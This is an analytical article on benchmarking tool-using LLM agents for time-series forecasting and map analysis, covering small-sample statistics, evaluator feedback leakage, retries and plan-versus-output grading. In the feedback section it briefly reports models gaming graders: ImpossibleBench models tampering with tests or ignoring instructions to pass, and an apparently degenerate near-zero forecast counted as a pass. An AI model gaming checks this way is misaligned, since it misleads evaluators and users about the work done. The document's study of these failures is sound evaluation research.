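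TS-Reasoner's average accuracy on these questions was 0.79, and every answer passed. If the chance level of its questions is between 0.62 and 0.74, as in the table, the adjusted score is between 0.19 and 0.46. That is clearly better than guessing, but lower than the 0.58 obtained by assuming a chance level of 0.5.

Most of this accuracy probably comes from the operator rather than the planner. CausalMatrixOP runs a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one variable help predict another, and the program then keeps the strongest pairs. When Ye and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B as the planner, average accuracy changed from 0.7915 to 0.7909. On weather questions with a known anomaly rate, the average F1 score and its standard deviation stayed the same to four decimal places, so the two planners almost certainly wrote equivalent programs for those questions.

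### How much 20 questions can show

With 20 questions per type of limit, each question changes the success rate by 5 percentage points. A confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit a result reasonably well. The table uses Wilson's method, which works better than the usual textbook formula when samples are small or rates are close to 0 or 1.

| Passed | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
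|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| 9 of 18 | 50% | 29% to 71% |
| 16 of 17 | 94% | 73% to 99% |
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 74 of 80 | 92.5% | 85% to 97% |
| 77 of 80 | 96% | 90% to 99% |

Even a perfect score on 20 questions is consistent with a system that would fail one question in seven. The uncertainty is probably larger, because questions from the same template are not independent.

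The effect of the custom-code operator on step-to-step limits, from 17 passes to 3, is far too large to be chance, but ARIMA's lead over TS-Reasoner could be. Because both systems answered the same questions, they should be compared only on the questions that one passed and the other failed. *TS-Reasoner* (2025), the paper on the unrelated system of the same name, uses McNemar's test, which makes this kind of comparison, to mark which differences in its results are significant.

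Even without results for each question, the totals limit how strong the evidence can be. The evidence for ARIMA's lead is strongest if the two systems differed on only three questions and ARIMA won them all. If each system were equally likely to win such a question, one of them would win all three a quarter of the time. For the five questions gained by removing retrieval, the same calculation gives a probability of at least one in 16. Neither result meets the usual standard of one in 20, nor does the loss of two questions when Ye and colleagues switched off TS-Reasoner's feedback. TS-Reasoner's lead over GPT-4o on the 18 variability questions does meet it, with a probability of about 2% at most.

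Average errors are uncertain too. GPT-4o's average error on those 18 questions was 0.013 lower than TS-Reasoner's, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.022, based on standard deviations of 0.05 for GPT-4o's nine forecasts and 0.06 for TS-Reasoner's 17. The data therefore don't show that GPT-4o was more accurate, even when it passed. The gap of 0.049 between ARIMA and TS-Reasoner is about twice its standard error, so it is more likely to be real.

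These calculations don't account for variation between runs. Ye and colleagues ran each experiment once at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token, and at 0 it picks the most probable one. This makes results easier to reproduce but can hide how close a decision was. Suppose a planner gives a 51% probability to a program that crashes and 49% to one that works. At temperature 0, the run fails, while a user with a higher setting would get a working program about half the time. A small change to the prompt could also turn the failure into a success.

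Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical outputs, because small rounding differences on a provider's servers can change which token ranks highest. Some forecasting models, including Chronos, also make predictions by drawing random samples, which the language model's temperature doesn't affect.

Repeating the same 80 questions five times would show how much of the result depends on randomness in the system, but it would not amount to a test of 400 questions. Estimating the success rate more precisely requires new questions.

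GPT-4o's scores differ considerably between two versions of the TS-Reasoner paper. In the early version, Ye and colleagues report results that correspond to 42 of 80 passes on questions without companion data and 66 of 80 on questions about several grids at once. In the published version, the figures are 59 and 56. TS-Reasoner's own results on these questions are identical in both versions, so the questions probably did not change. The early experiments ran GPT-4o's code in a plain Python interpreter, and the later ones used CodeAct. CodeAct's error messages could explain the gain of 17 questions, but probably not the loss of 10. The earlier result of 82.5% on the questions about several grids lies outside the 95% interval around the later 56 of 80, which runs from 59% to 79%.

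## Feedback and repeated attempts

A planner that can read an error message and try again usually scores higher than one that has to submit its first program. Whether the higher score reflects better analysis depends on the feedback. Some feedback contains only what a user would have anyway, while some reveals part of the true answer.

### Four kinds of feedback

The table uses the question with 108 minutes of past load, a 68-minute forecast and a minimum load of 0.70 megawatts. The table's scores are invented.

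| Kind of feedback | Example | What the planner learns | Could a working system produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution error | Python cannot multiply a list by a decimal | The program crashed, and why | Yes |
| Rule violation | The forecast has 67 values, or drops to 0.68 megawatts | The answer breaks a condition in the question | Yes |
| Quality estimate | The method had a MAPE of 0.05 on the last 11 known minutes | How well the method works on past data | Yes |
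| Evaluator's verdict | Status 0, or a MAPE of 0.12 on the next 68 minutes | Something about the true answer | Not until the 68 minutes have passed |

Even pass-or-fail feedback helps a planner that can retry. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a planner that guesses a different option each time will have passed 25% of the time after one attempt, 50% after two and 100% after four. On an anomaly question, a planner told that all 0s failed can submit all 1s, which passes TSAIA's test whenever the series has an anomaly.

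A numerical score reveals more. Suppose the question asks for a single load and the planner submits 100 megawatts. If the evaluator returns a MAPE of 0.20, the true load must be either 125 or 83.3 megawatts. The planner can find out which by submitting 125 next, since the score will be 0 if the load is 125 and 0.50 if it is 83.3.

### How TS-Reasoner regenerates a program

TS-Reasoner's planner never edits a single line of a program. It writes the whole program again, a step called regeneration, and the loop works like this:

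1. The planner reads the question, the operator definitions and the solved examples, and writes a complete program.
2. The executor runs it. If a line fails, the executor returns the error message.
3. The planner writes a new program, using the original question and examples together with its last program and the error. It can do this up to *k* times.
4. If the program runs and contains a forecasting operator, the planner can receive the forecast's MAPE and try a different forecaster.
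5. The executor keeps a memory of the programs it has run for the question. If the planner returns to one of them, the executor runs it to completion and the loop ends.

An earlier version of the TS-Reasoner paper, *Multi-Step Time Series Inference Agent for Reasoning and Automated Task Execution* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), adds that the error message identifies the operator where the program stopped. It also states that a repeated program gets no further quality feedback. The planner therefore makes its final choice by resubmitting an earlier program.

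The value of *k* matters for any comparison, but Ye and colleagues describe it only as a predefined maximum. In their cost estimate, they assume at most five turns. With five turns, a planner could try four forecasters and use the last turn to return to the best one.

### Choosing among six forecasters

The planner's prompt lists six models for UniPreOP, the operator that forecasts a series from its own past: TEMPO, ARIMA, Chronos, Moirai, TabPFN and Lag-Llama. The legitimate way to choose among them is to test them on known data that has been held back. If the history covered 108 minutes, each model would receive the first 97 minutes and predict the last 11. The planner would then run the most accurate model on all 108 minutes to forecast the next 68.

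These results are invented:

| Forecaster | MAPE on the 11 held-back minutes | MAPE on the 68 future minutes |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| TabPFN | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Chronos | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Moirai | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| TEMPO | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Lag-Llama | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The planner picks ARIMA, the worst of the six forecasters. This could happen if the load was steady for those 11 minutes, which suits ARIMA's smooth forecasts, and then began its evening rise. Picking a forecaster at random would have given an average error of 0.105. A planner with access to the errors in the last column would have picked Chronos, with an error of 0.08.

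The correct result to report for this planner is 0.13. Reporting 0.03 would be wrong because the planner chose ARIMA for its low error on those same 11 minutes. Getting 0.08 would require knowing the future values in advance.

A longer holdout would be more reliable, but it leaves less data to forecast from. Holding back 68 minutes to match the length of the forecast would leave only 40 minutes of history. The problem is smaller on some questions about several grids. One supplies 1,030 minutes of history and asks for a 26-minute forecast, so the last 10% is about 103 minutes, four times as long as the forecast.

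Access to the true errors helps a planner even when no forecaster is better on average than the others. Suppose all six have an average MAPE of 0.10, and their errors on each question are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03. The lowest of the six errors will average about 0.062. A planner that could always pick the forecaster with the lowest error would therefore have an average error 38% lower than any single forecaster's, without having learned anything about the series. Real forecasters tend to have high errors on the same questions, which would make the gain smaller.

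### Does TS-Reasoner's quality feedback leak the answer?

The published account is unclear about whether the feedback gives the planner information about the answer. Ye and colleagues write that the feedback comes from the last 10% of each series and that the final evaluation uses only the unseen future, which would mean the planner learns nothing about the answer. But in describing the benchmark, they also write that its evaluators can produce signals such as MAPE "by comparing predictions to ground truth", to simulate feedback from an expert.

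The two statements can both be true. The held-back loads are recorded values, so comparing against them is also comparing against ground truth. The second statement may also describe a capability of the evaluators that the experiments did not use. However, an expert who could score a forecast of tomorrow's load would have to know that load, so simulating the expert would leak the answer.

The planner's prompt adds to the doubt because in it Ye and colleagues instruct the model to prefer forecasters with a lower MAPE and to aim for "a status of 1 in the evaluation result", meaning a pass. The evaluator could set a provisional status from the format, the constraint and the held-back data, but the prompt does not specify this.

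Two printed evaluations show what the evaluator's output can contain. For a load forecast with a MAPE of 0.0756, the evaluator returned a status of 1 and a message that the error "exceeds the threshold 0.01". The forecast passed, so 0.01 cannot be the pass mark. It may be the target below which the planner stops trying other forecasters. For a causal question, the output includes the complete true grid as well as the accuracy. A planner that received this output could copy the grid. Nothing in the paper suggests that it did, and the prompt offers intermediate evaluation only for forecasting operators.

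That restriction makes sense, because a holdout works only for forecasting, where the user's past loads are known and a system can test itself on them. Past temperatures have no anomaly labels and business data have no grid of causes, so an F1 score or a causal accuracy sent to the planner would have to be computed from the true answer.

The paper's history doesn't settle the question. The 2026 version describes the holdout, while two earlier versions, *Multi-Step Time Series Inference Agent* and *Domain-Oriented Time Series Inference Agents*, describe the quality feedback without it. Yet all three report the same main forecasting results for TS-Reasoner, with 12 success rates and 12 average errors that match to the last printed digit.

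The published scores most likely come from the original runs, because rerunning the questions with a different signal would probably have changed the planner's choice of forecaster at least once and moved at least one average. It is unclear which signal the original runs used. They may have used the holdout, with the earlier versions leaving out that detail, or they may have compared forecasts with the true future.

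The failures are some evidence against a full leak. On the 80 questions without companion data, about five of TS-Reasoner's six failures were forecasts that broke the limit in the question. A planner that received its final status and had retries left should have been able to fix some of these.

The reviews may contain an answer. Under TMLR's *guidelines for reviewers*, reviews become public once all of them are in, and the authors' responses are visible immediately. Readers can therefore check the paper's OpenReview page to see whether a reviewer asked about leakage and what the researchers replied.

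### What the feedback was worth

Ye and colleagues measured the effect of feedback by removing it in stages. The table converts their percentages to counts out of the 80 questions without companion data. Its last column treats each failure as a MAPE of 1.

| System | Passed | Average MAPE of passing forecasts | Average with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TS-Reasoner | 74 (92.5%) | 0.103 | 0.17 |
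| Without quality feedback | 73 (91.3%) | 0.099 | 0.18 |
| Without quality feedback or error messages | 72 (90.0%) | 0.109 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o writing free code, no special operators | 59 (73.8%) | 0.222 | 0.42 |

Removing both kinds of feedback reduced the number of questions passed by two, and removing the operators reduced it by another 13. The researchers conclude that feedback plays "a critical role in securing a high success rate", but their figures support a weaker claim, since a system with no feedback still passed 90% of the questions.

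The last step also changed more than the operators. The free-code version no longer had the solved examples, but it received error messages because it ran in CodeAct.

The average error of the passing forecasts was slightly lower without quality feedback. One question could account for the difference. If the feedback turned one failure into a pass with a MAPE of about 0.4 and the other 73 forecasts stayed the same, the average would rise from 0.099 to 0.103. This fits the researchers' observation that forecasts with a MAPE above 1 began to appear when they removed the feedback. Such feedback would help the planner abandon a very inaccurate forecaster but do little to help it find the best one.

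This result also limits how much a leak could have mattered on these questions. A planner that chose freely among six forecasters by their true errors should have had a clearly lower average, as in the calculation above. But the printed program for this type of question uses MultiPreOP, which handles several variables at once and offers only TimeGPT and linear regression. With two equally good forecasters, the same calculation gives an average of 0.083, and if one is usually worse than the other, the gain would be close to zero. The planner may have had more forecasters to choose from on the questions about several grids, which the ablation does not cover.

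The most useful message might be a warning that a forecast breaks a stated limit, though this warning seems to have had little effect. A system can check for this without the actual future values, since the forecast and the limit are already in its memory. If TS-Reasoner had repaired the five forecasts that broke their limits, it would have passed 79 of the 80 questions.

Programs built from tested operators rarely crash, so there were few failures that error messages could help fix. Error messages are more useful to a system that writes free-form code. If the ReAct agent had received them and each retry had fixed half of the remaining failures, four retries would have cut its execution errors from 34% of these questions to 2%.

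### What the competing systems received

In the 2026 version of their paper, Ye and colleagues moved GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek from the earlier version's plain Python interpreter to CodeAct, which added error messages and a limit on turns. The counts below, inferred from the published rates, cover all 235 forecasting questions.

| System | Feedback in the earlier version | Passed | Feedback in the 2026 version | Passed |
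|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None described | 177 | Error messages | 177 |
| o1 | None described | 186 | Error messages | 190 |
| DeepSeek | None described | 152 | Error messages | 196 |
| ReAct agent | No error messages | 176 | No error messages | 176 |
| TS-Reasoner | Error messages and quality feedback | 224 | Error messages and quality feedback | 224 |

GPT-4o's gains and losses across the three groups of questions canceled out, while DeepSeek gained 44 passes. The new software, prompts and any updates to the models could all have contributed to these results, so the table does not isolate the effect of error messages. It does show that the same conditions can help some models much more than others.

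More passes sometimes came with worse forecasts. On the questions that cover several grids and limit variability, DeepSeek's passes rose from 7 to 11 of 20, but their average MAPE rose from 0.003 to 0.909. Most of the later forecasts were probably close to zero throughout. A model that keeps getting errors can stop them by returning something simple, which a loose success test counts as an improvement.

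The comparison became fairer in 2026 but is still uneven. TS-Reasoner's planner is the only language model in the table that received quality feedback. The paper uses *k* for both TS-Reasoner's retries and the competitors' turns but gives no value for either. ReAct's forecasting results are identical in both versions, so it seems to have kept its original handicap. TSAIA avoids this problem by giving all eight of its models the same software and six turns each.

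### Feedback in other tool-using systems

*m&m's* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested feedback more systematically, using tasks that involve images, text and sound. Its toolbox has 33 tools: 13 machine learning models, 11 image-processing modules from VisProg and 9 public online services. The main evaluation tested ten language models on 882 tasks, 653 of which needed three tools.

They compared three sources of feedback:

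- A parser reports when it cannot read the plan as JSON or Python.
- A verifier reports when a tool does not exist, cannot accept the previous tool's output, or has the wrong argument names.
- An executor runs the plan and returns the outputs or errors.

Verification and execution feedback helped the models write plans that ran and used the right argument names, but did not necessarily help them choose the right tools. The gains were smaller for larger models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, which already did well with only the parser.

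One of the tasks shows why tool choice is harder to fix. A user wants to learn about a garment in a photograph. The correct plan identifies it as a kimono with an image classifier and then looks up the word on Wikipedia. If the planner uses a captioning tool instead, the Wikipedia tool accepts the caption because it is text, and the verifier reports no error. The plan runs but may return a page about something else in the picture. The planner would have to detect from the output that it had chosen the wrong tool.

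Ma and colleagues also found that models did better when they wrote the whole plan at once than when they wrote one step, saw the result and continued. The gap was smaller for the larger models. This favors TS-Reasoner's method of regenerating whole programs, at least for short plans of one to three tools.

Work on programming had already shown that retries should be compared with fresh attempts. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023), models wrote a program, explained why it failed its tests and then repaired it. The gains over writing more programs from scratch with the same budget were often modest and sometimes absent. The main obstacle was diagnosis. When human programmers explained the errors in place of GPT-4, the share of successful repairs rose from 33% to 53%.

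In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to review their answers without any outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school word problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. But when the researchers used the true answers to decide when a model should stop, GPT-3.5's accuracy on five-option common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%.

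Most of that improvement could come from elimination, because the model was told, based on the true answers, which of its answers to change. A model that starts at 75.8% and replaces each wrong answer with a random choice from the remaining options would reach 81.9% after one retry and 87.9% after two.

More recent results also suggest that the source of the feedback matters. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui tested 14 models and found that, in 64.5% of cases on average, they failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when a user presented the same errors. A planner may therefore benefit from a message from the executor, even if it could in principle have found the error by rereading its program.

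Gwiazda and colleagues' 2026 exam generator shows the same limit as *m&m's*. A round of rewriting fixed most of the templates that crashed but did not reduce the share of templates on which the weaker model beat the stronger one.

Feedback from a grader can also encourage a model to satisfy the grader instead of the user. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered programming tests to contradict the written instructions. A model could pass only by ignoring the instructions or tampering with the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of these tasks. A time series planner that sees the evaluator's verdict has a similar incentive to find any output that passes.

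### Reporting scores with retries

A benchmark can report how many questions a system passed on its first attempt and how the total grew with each retry. The success rates below are invented:

| Attempts allowed | Operator system | Free-code system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | 91% | 73% |
| 5 | 92% | 84% |

The gap between the operator system and the free-code system is 32 points when the operator system gets five attempts and the free-code system gets one, but 8 points when both get five. First-attempt and later scores are both useful, since a company may care about the final result while a researcher wants to know how well the planner composes a program before it receives any error feedback.

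The score after several attempts should refer to the answer that the system finally submits. Programming benchmarks often use a different measure, pass@*k*, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues popularized in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It estimates the chance that at least one of *k* programs is correct. If a model writes *n* programs and *c* of them pass, then:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

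Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If 3 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.92. Pass@5 is a fair measure for a programmer who has tests to find the working program, but an engineer with five load forecasts cannot tell which one will be accurate. For the engineer, the useful figure is how often the system picks a good one.

Two systems given the same number of attempts can use different amounts of computation. Excluding earlier programs and feedback, five turns with TS-Reasoner's long prompt and short programs use about 13,200 input tokens and 315 output tokens. A free-code agent with a 500-token prompt that writes 600 tokens a turn would use 2,500 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens. TS-Reasoner may also run several large forecasting models or ask a language model for custom code. A fair comparison would include the limit on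 turns, the tokens used and the number of forecasts each system tested.

The free-code agents should also get the same feedback on forecast quality as TS-Reasoner. Researchers could give every system a function that takes a forecasting method, runs it on the first 90% of the history and returns its error on the rest. AutoGluon already chooses and combines forecasters by their accuracy on held-back data, so it is a good baseline for this part of TS-Reasoner's work.

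The final test should use data that played no part in the feedback. In the 108-minute question, the feedback function would receive only the question and the 108 known loads. The evaluator would hold the next 68 loads in a separate process and grade only one forecast.

Researchers can test whether the feedback is separate from the answer by replacing the 68 true loads with random numbers and rerunning the system with the same question and stated limit. If nothing leaks, the planner should write the same programs and submit the same forecast, apart from the small variations that occur even at temperature 0. The final score will be poor because the forecast is graded against random numbers. But if the planner chose a different forecaster, and repeated runs on the original data did not produce that change, it would mean that the feedback depends on the answer. Ye and colleagues have released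 TS-Reasoner's code and data, so other researchers could try this on the questions behind its published scores.

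## Grading the choice of tools instead of the answer

TS-Reasoner's scores don't show whether its failures on the weather questions came from bad programs or from a weak anomaly detector. To distinguish these causes, an evaluator has to look at the program. Some benchmarks do this by comparing the program with a reference plan, which is a list of operators or a complete program that an expert wrote for the same question.

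### Tools, order and arguments

The simplest comparison looks only at the names of the tools. If *A* is the set of tools in the model's program and *R* is the set in the reference plan, then:

tool F1 = 2 × |*A* ∩ *R*| / (|*A*| + |*R*|)

Here |*A* ∩ *R*| is the number of tools in both sets. This is the F1 score used for anomaly labels, applied to tools instead of hours.

Suppose the reference plan is the four-line weather program, which uses three different tools: AnomalDetOP (twice), calibrateThreshOP and convertBinaryOP. One planner scores both series with AnomalDetOP, uses RefGenOP to generate a function that marks every test hour scoring above the highest normal hour, and runs the function with ApplyOP. The method is sound and doesn't need the scores to follow a bell curve. With equal numbers of normal and test hours, it would raise about one false alarm on average. But only one of the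 planner's three tools is in the reference plan, so its plan's tool F1 is 2 × 1/(3 + 3) = 0.33.

Another planner copies the reference program but makes the earlier mistake of calibrating on the raw normal temperatures. Its program misses every anomaly but still gets a tool F1 of 1.

Checking the order of the steps doesn't help here. *GeoAgentBench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures of order. Shared order is the length of the longest sequence of steps that appears in both the program and the reference, allowing gaps, divided by the number of reference steps. Exact start counts only the steps that match before the first difference. The table adds a program that scores both series before it calculates the threshold, a change in order that doesn't affect the labels.

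| Program | Tool F1 | Shared order | Exact start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes its own threshold rule | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Sound labels |
| Scores both series first | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Same labels as the reference |
| Calibrates on raw temperatures | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Misses every anomaly |

The only program with three perfect scores is the one that fails.

To catch the faulty program's mistake, an evaluator has to compare argument values, because the argument names are all correct. Four of the five values match the reference, which gives a score of 0.80, still high for a program that finds nothing. Comparing values exactly also penalizes harmless differences, such as a variable called `baseline` instead of `normal_scores`.

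Yu and colleagues designed a parameter score to avoid some of these problems. It is the share of reference steps for which the model used the right tool with equivalent arguments. File names don't have to match, because the scoring method records which file in the model's run corresponds to which file in the reference. It uses the model's last call to each tool, so failed early attempts don't count against the model, and it ignores free choices such as a map's title. The faulty weather program would score three out of four.

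### How m&m's scores a plan

The m&m's benchmark of image, text and sound tasks relies mainly on plan scores. Ma and colleagues argue that many of its requests have no single correct output. For example, many different pictures could satisfy a user who wants an eye-catching one for a blog post about baseball.

The results for GPT-4, writing whole plans in JSON, depend heavily on how much of the plan has to match:

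| What the score measures | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Plan runs without an error (pass rate) | 97.7% |
| Tool F1 | 88.5% |
| F1 for the links between tools | 78.8% |
| Whole plan has the right tools in the right order | 70.6% |
| Argument values also match, allowing different wording | 41% to 43% |
| Argument values also match exactly | About 15% |

The plans are almost the same in every row, apart from small differences in the feedback GPT-4 received. The task would look nearly solved to a reader who saw only the pass rate, but the last row alone would make GPT-4 look hardly able to do it.

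Ma and colleagues tried to give credit for valid alternatives. For each tool, they searched for other tools that accept the same input and produce the same type of output, and asked GPT-4 for tools with the same function. They checked the candidates by hand and combined them into complete plans. For example, a plan that classifies an image and then generates text has three alternatives, in which a captioning tool, a question-answering tool or an object detector replaces the classifier.

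Accepting these plans raised most accuracy figures by 1 to 5 percentage points. GPT-4's rose from 70.6% to 72.4%. The gain may be small because few of the rejected plans were valid, or because the method mostly swaps individual tools and would probably miss a valid plan with a different structure. The method can also accept plans it shouldn't, since its alternatives include captioning, which could lead to the wrong page in the earlier kimono task.

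Ma and colleagues also graded outputs on 210 requests whose reference plans gave good, repeatable results. Tool F1, which scores the plan's choice of tools, ranked six models in the same order as the output score, from Llama 2 7B (30% and 8%) to GPT-4 (88% and 61%). Part of this agreement comes from the grading method, because the evaluator treated the reference plan's output as the correct answer.

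The plan score and the output score stopped agreeing when the same model planned differently. When Gemini Pro planned one step at a time instead of all at once, the share of its plans that matched the reference fell from 42% to 25%, while its output score rose from 44% to 46%. The two scores cover different sets of requests, but a developer who relied on the plan score might have rejected a method that worked just as well.

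A correct plan can also produce a bad answer. Three annotators approved 1,565 plans, but the researchers then removed 349 of them (22%) because they gave poor results when run. In many of these, a tool in the middle of the plan returned something wrong or empty. Plan grading is useful in such cases because a planner shouldn't lose credit for a faulty image classifier.

### What five geospatial benchmarks grade

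Researchers now test these choices on map analysis, because its tasks need long chains of tools and often end in a map or data file instead of a number. The descriptions below come from Yu and colleagues and from Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GISAgentBench*.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What it grades |
|---|---|---|
| GeoAnalystBench | 50 | Similarity to an expert's code |
| GeoBenchX | 202 | Solution steps, which a language model compares with a reference |
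| GeoPlan-Bench | – | Sequence of calls to mocked tools |
| GeoAgentBench | 53 | Calls to real tools, and the final map |
| GISAgentBench | 349 | The output file, with the steps as a diagnostic |

Yu and colleagues criticize the first three benchmarks for not testing whether an analysis works when it runs. They argue that GeoAnalystBench rewards code that looks like the expert's, GeoBenchX checks only whether a written plan is coherent, and GeoPlan-Bench returns invented tool results. A plan can look right in all three and still crash when run on real data, for example because two map layers use different coordinate systems.

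These claims about competing benchmarks need some caution. Pothuri and colleagues agree that GeoAnalystBench grades code similarity, but they describe GeoBenchX as a test of agents that call tools, with 23 tools available. If they are right, the criticism that GeoBenchX grades only written plans is wrong, though its judge still grades the steps, not the output. Their own claim that no earlier benchmark has an executable reference output is also questionable, because Yu and colleagues ran every reference plan in GeoAgentBench to produce the map used for grading.

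### GeoAgentBench: better plans and worse maps

GeoAgentBench gives its agents 117 working tools. Forty of its 53 tasks are adapted from GeoAnalystBench, and the other 13 come from a textbook. The reference plans average 6.7 tool calls.

The adaptation shows how much a plan score depends on how detailed the reference is. GeoAnalystBench describes an analysis of urban heat in seven steps, including "interpolate" and "average". Interpolation produces a grid of temperatures, but the averages have to be for census blocks, so the program needs a tool that summarizes the grid within each block. The seven-step plan omits this tool, so Yu and colleagues had to add it. A program that includes the tool would seem to have an extra step if it were graded against the original seven.

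The researchers tested seven models: two small open models, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Claude model and a Gemini model. (The text names the last two as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the results tables name them as Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5.) Each model worked in four ways. GPT-4o also served as the judge, comparing each final map with the reference map and giving it a mark out of 100. These are GPT-4o's own results:

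| How the agent worked | Tool F1 | Shared order | Map score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called tools directly | 69% | 52% | 51.0 |
| Alternated reasoning and tool calls (ReAct) | 81% | 62% | 55.6 |
| Wrote a full plan, then ran it unchanged | 84% | 62% | 3.7 |
| Wrote a plan, then corrected errors at each step | 80% | 61% | 59.1 |

GPT-4o had its highest tool F1 with the fixed plan, the method that produced almost no usable maps. Its parameter score also rose, from 33% with direct calls to 37% with the fixed plan. The other six models also had map scores below 4 with the fixed plan.

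Yu and colleagues explain that a fixed plan can't recover from an error, so one wrong file path or coordinate conversion ruins everything that follows. This is consistent with how the scores work, since an agent that gets six of seven steps right has a parameter score of 86% but may produce no map because of the step it missed. However, near-zero results from both strong and weak models could also come from a shared fault in the software that ran the plans.

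The Claude model achieved the best overall result, a tool F1 of 85% and a map score of 79, when it planned first and corrected errors along the way. No model scored above 54% on parameters with any method. Yu and colleagues name coordinate systems and spatial thresholds as typical difficulties but don't count failures by type.

### GISAgentBench: most of the steps, few of the answers

GISAgentBench takes its tasks from questions that practitioners asked on GIS Stack Exchange, a public forum, and changes the locations and data so that no published answer exists. Every agent has the same 128 functions. Claude Fable 5 wrote the reference solutions, which average 11.7 calls, and three experts traced them by hand.

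The main score is the share of tasks with a correct output file. Numbers generally have to be within 0.01% of the reference, so an area of 1,000,000 square meters can be off by no more than 100. Pothuri and colleagues also report a closeness score that gives partial credit. They tested six models in July 2026:

| Model | Tasks solved | Closeness of output |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.7% | 0.66 |
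| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.5% | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 17.8% | 0.44 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.3% | 0.38 |

The same agents performed 68% to 83% of the operations in the reference plans. Pothuri and colleagues calculate this coverage generously: they group functions that do the same job, accept substitutes, and ignore order, arguments and extra steps.

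The correlation between coverage and success is 0.98 across the six models but only 0.42 across individual runs. A plan score may therefore be good enough to rank models but a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right.

Even the 0.42 correlation is partly a product of the method. If any model solved a task without one of the reference operations, the researchers removed that operation from the requirements, so every successful run has full coverage. The correlation is modest because failed runs also covered many of the required operations. If Gemini was the model with 83% coverage, its failed runs must have averaged about 75%.

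In 156 of the 349 tasks (45%), at least one operation in the expert-checked plan turned out to be unnecessary. The true share is probably higher, because this method can't find unnecessary steps in tasks that no model solved.

In one task, the agent must count the destinations within a mile of each starting point. The reference builds a table of nearby pairs, counts the rows and joins the counts back to the map. Gemini replaced most of this with a single function that joins features within a given distance, and its output was correct. Not counting functions that only inspect data, the reference uses six different tools, and Gemini used four if its renaming and cleanup took one tool each. Only the coordinate conversion appears in both sets, so Gemini's tool F1 would be 2 × 1/(6 + 4) = 0.20.

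Grading the output can also reject valid work. Another task asks for one point inside each neighborhood of the San Francisco Bay Area. DeepSeek chose the points before converting the coordinates, while the reference converted first. DeepSeek's points differed from the reference's but were still inside the right neighborhoods, and the evaluator gave the output a closeness of 0. Pothuri and colleagues call these the wrong points. Their reading is defensible because the task specifies a coordinate system for the computation, but the output would still serve a user who only needed a point in each neighborhood. A grader could test for that by checking whether each point lies inside its neighborhood's polygon.

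### Which failures a plan comparison can find

Pothuri and colleagues labeled 1,381 failed runs from notes written during scoring. A run could have more than one label. These were the most common, along with the label for errors inside a call:

| Failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| A required operation is missing | 28.3% |
| Operations are in the wrong order | 18.4% |
| The agent repeats or undoes steps | 14.4% |
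| All operations are present, with no visible cause | 14.1% |
| Every model fails the task in the same way | 13.8% |
| The agent uses the wrong tool | 13.4% |
| A parameter or formula is wrong | 7.8% |

The researchers conclude that the failures are mostly in the plan and less often in individual calls. The fourth row weakens that conclusion because it covers runs that had every required operation in a valid order but still produced a wrong output, and the sequence of tool names doesn't show why. A run with a wrong distance or column would fall in this row. If all of those runs had argument errors, the share with such errors could be as high as 22%. Yu and colleagues, who did check arguments, see parameters as the main obstacle. The tasks and models differ, but each group found the kind of error that its method was best at detecting.

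The failures in the fifth row may be due to faults in the tasks. If each of these tasks accounts for six failed runs, there are about 32 of them, and leaving them out would raise Gemini's success rate from 33% to 36%.

### Code similarity and GISclaw's borrowed plan

GeoAnalystBench uses CodeBLEU, which compares the text of two programs. CodeBLEU averages four scores for how well the programs match: their sequences of words and symbols, the same sequences with extra weight on Python keywords, their grammatical structure, and the paths from where a variable gets its value to where the program uses it. Two programs can do the same analysis but match poorly, because Python's map libraries offer several ways to draw a zone around a road or combine two layers.

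Han, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *GISclaw*, provide a good test of the measure. Their system writes free-form Python, and they ran it on all 50 GeoAnalystBench tasks three times with each of six models. They had first rewritten the expert solutions to use open-source libraries. These are four of the models, working as single agents:

| Model | Task success | Output accuracy when successful | CodeBLEU |
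|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0.56 | 0.172 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97% | 0.64 | 0.126 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 52% | 0.55 | 0.162 |

CodeBLEU ranks DeepSeek last, although DeepSeek's successful outputs were the most accurate of the four models'. CodeBLEU also gives nearly the same score to a model that finished every task and one that finished about half. Han and colleagues recommend comparing the map operations in the code instead, which is close to tool F1. That score ranks DeepSeek (0.63) above Qwen (0.52), but it does not check parameters either.

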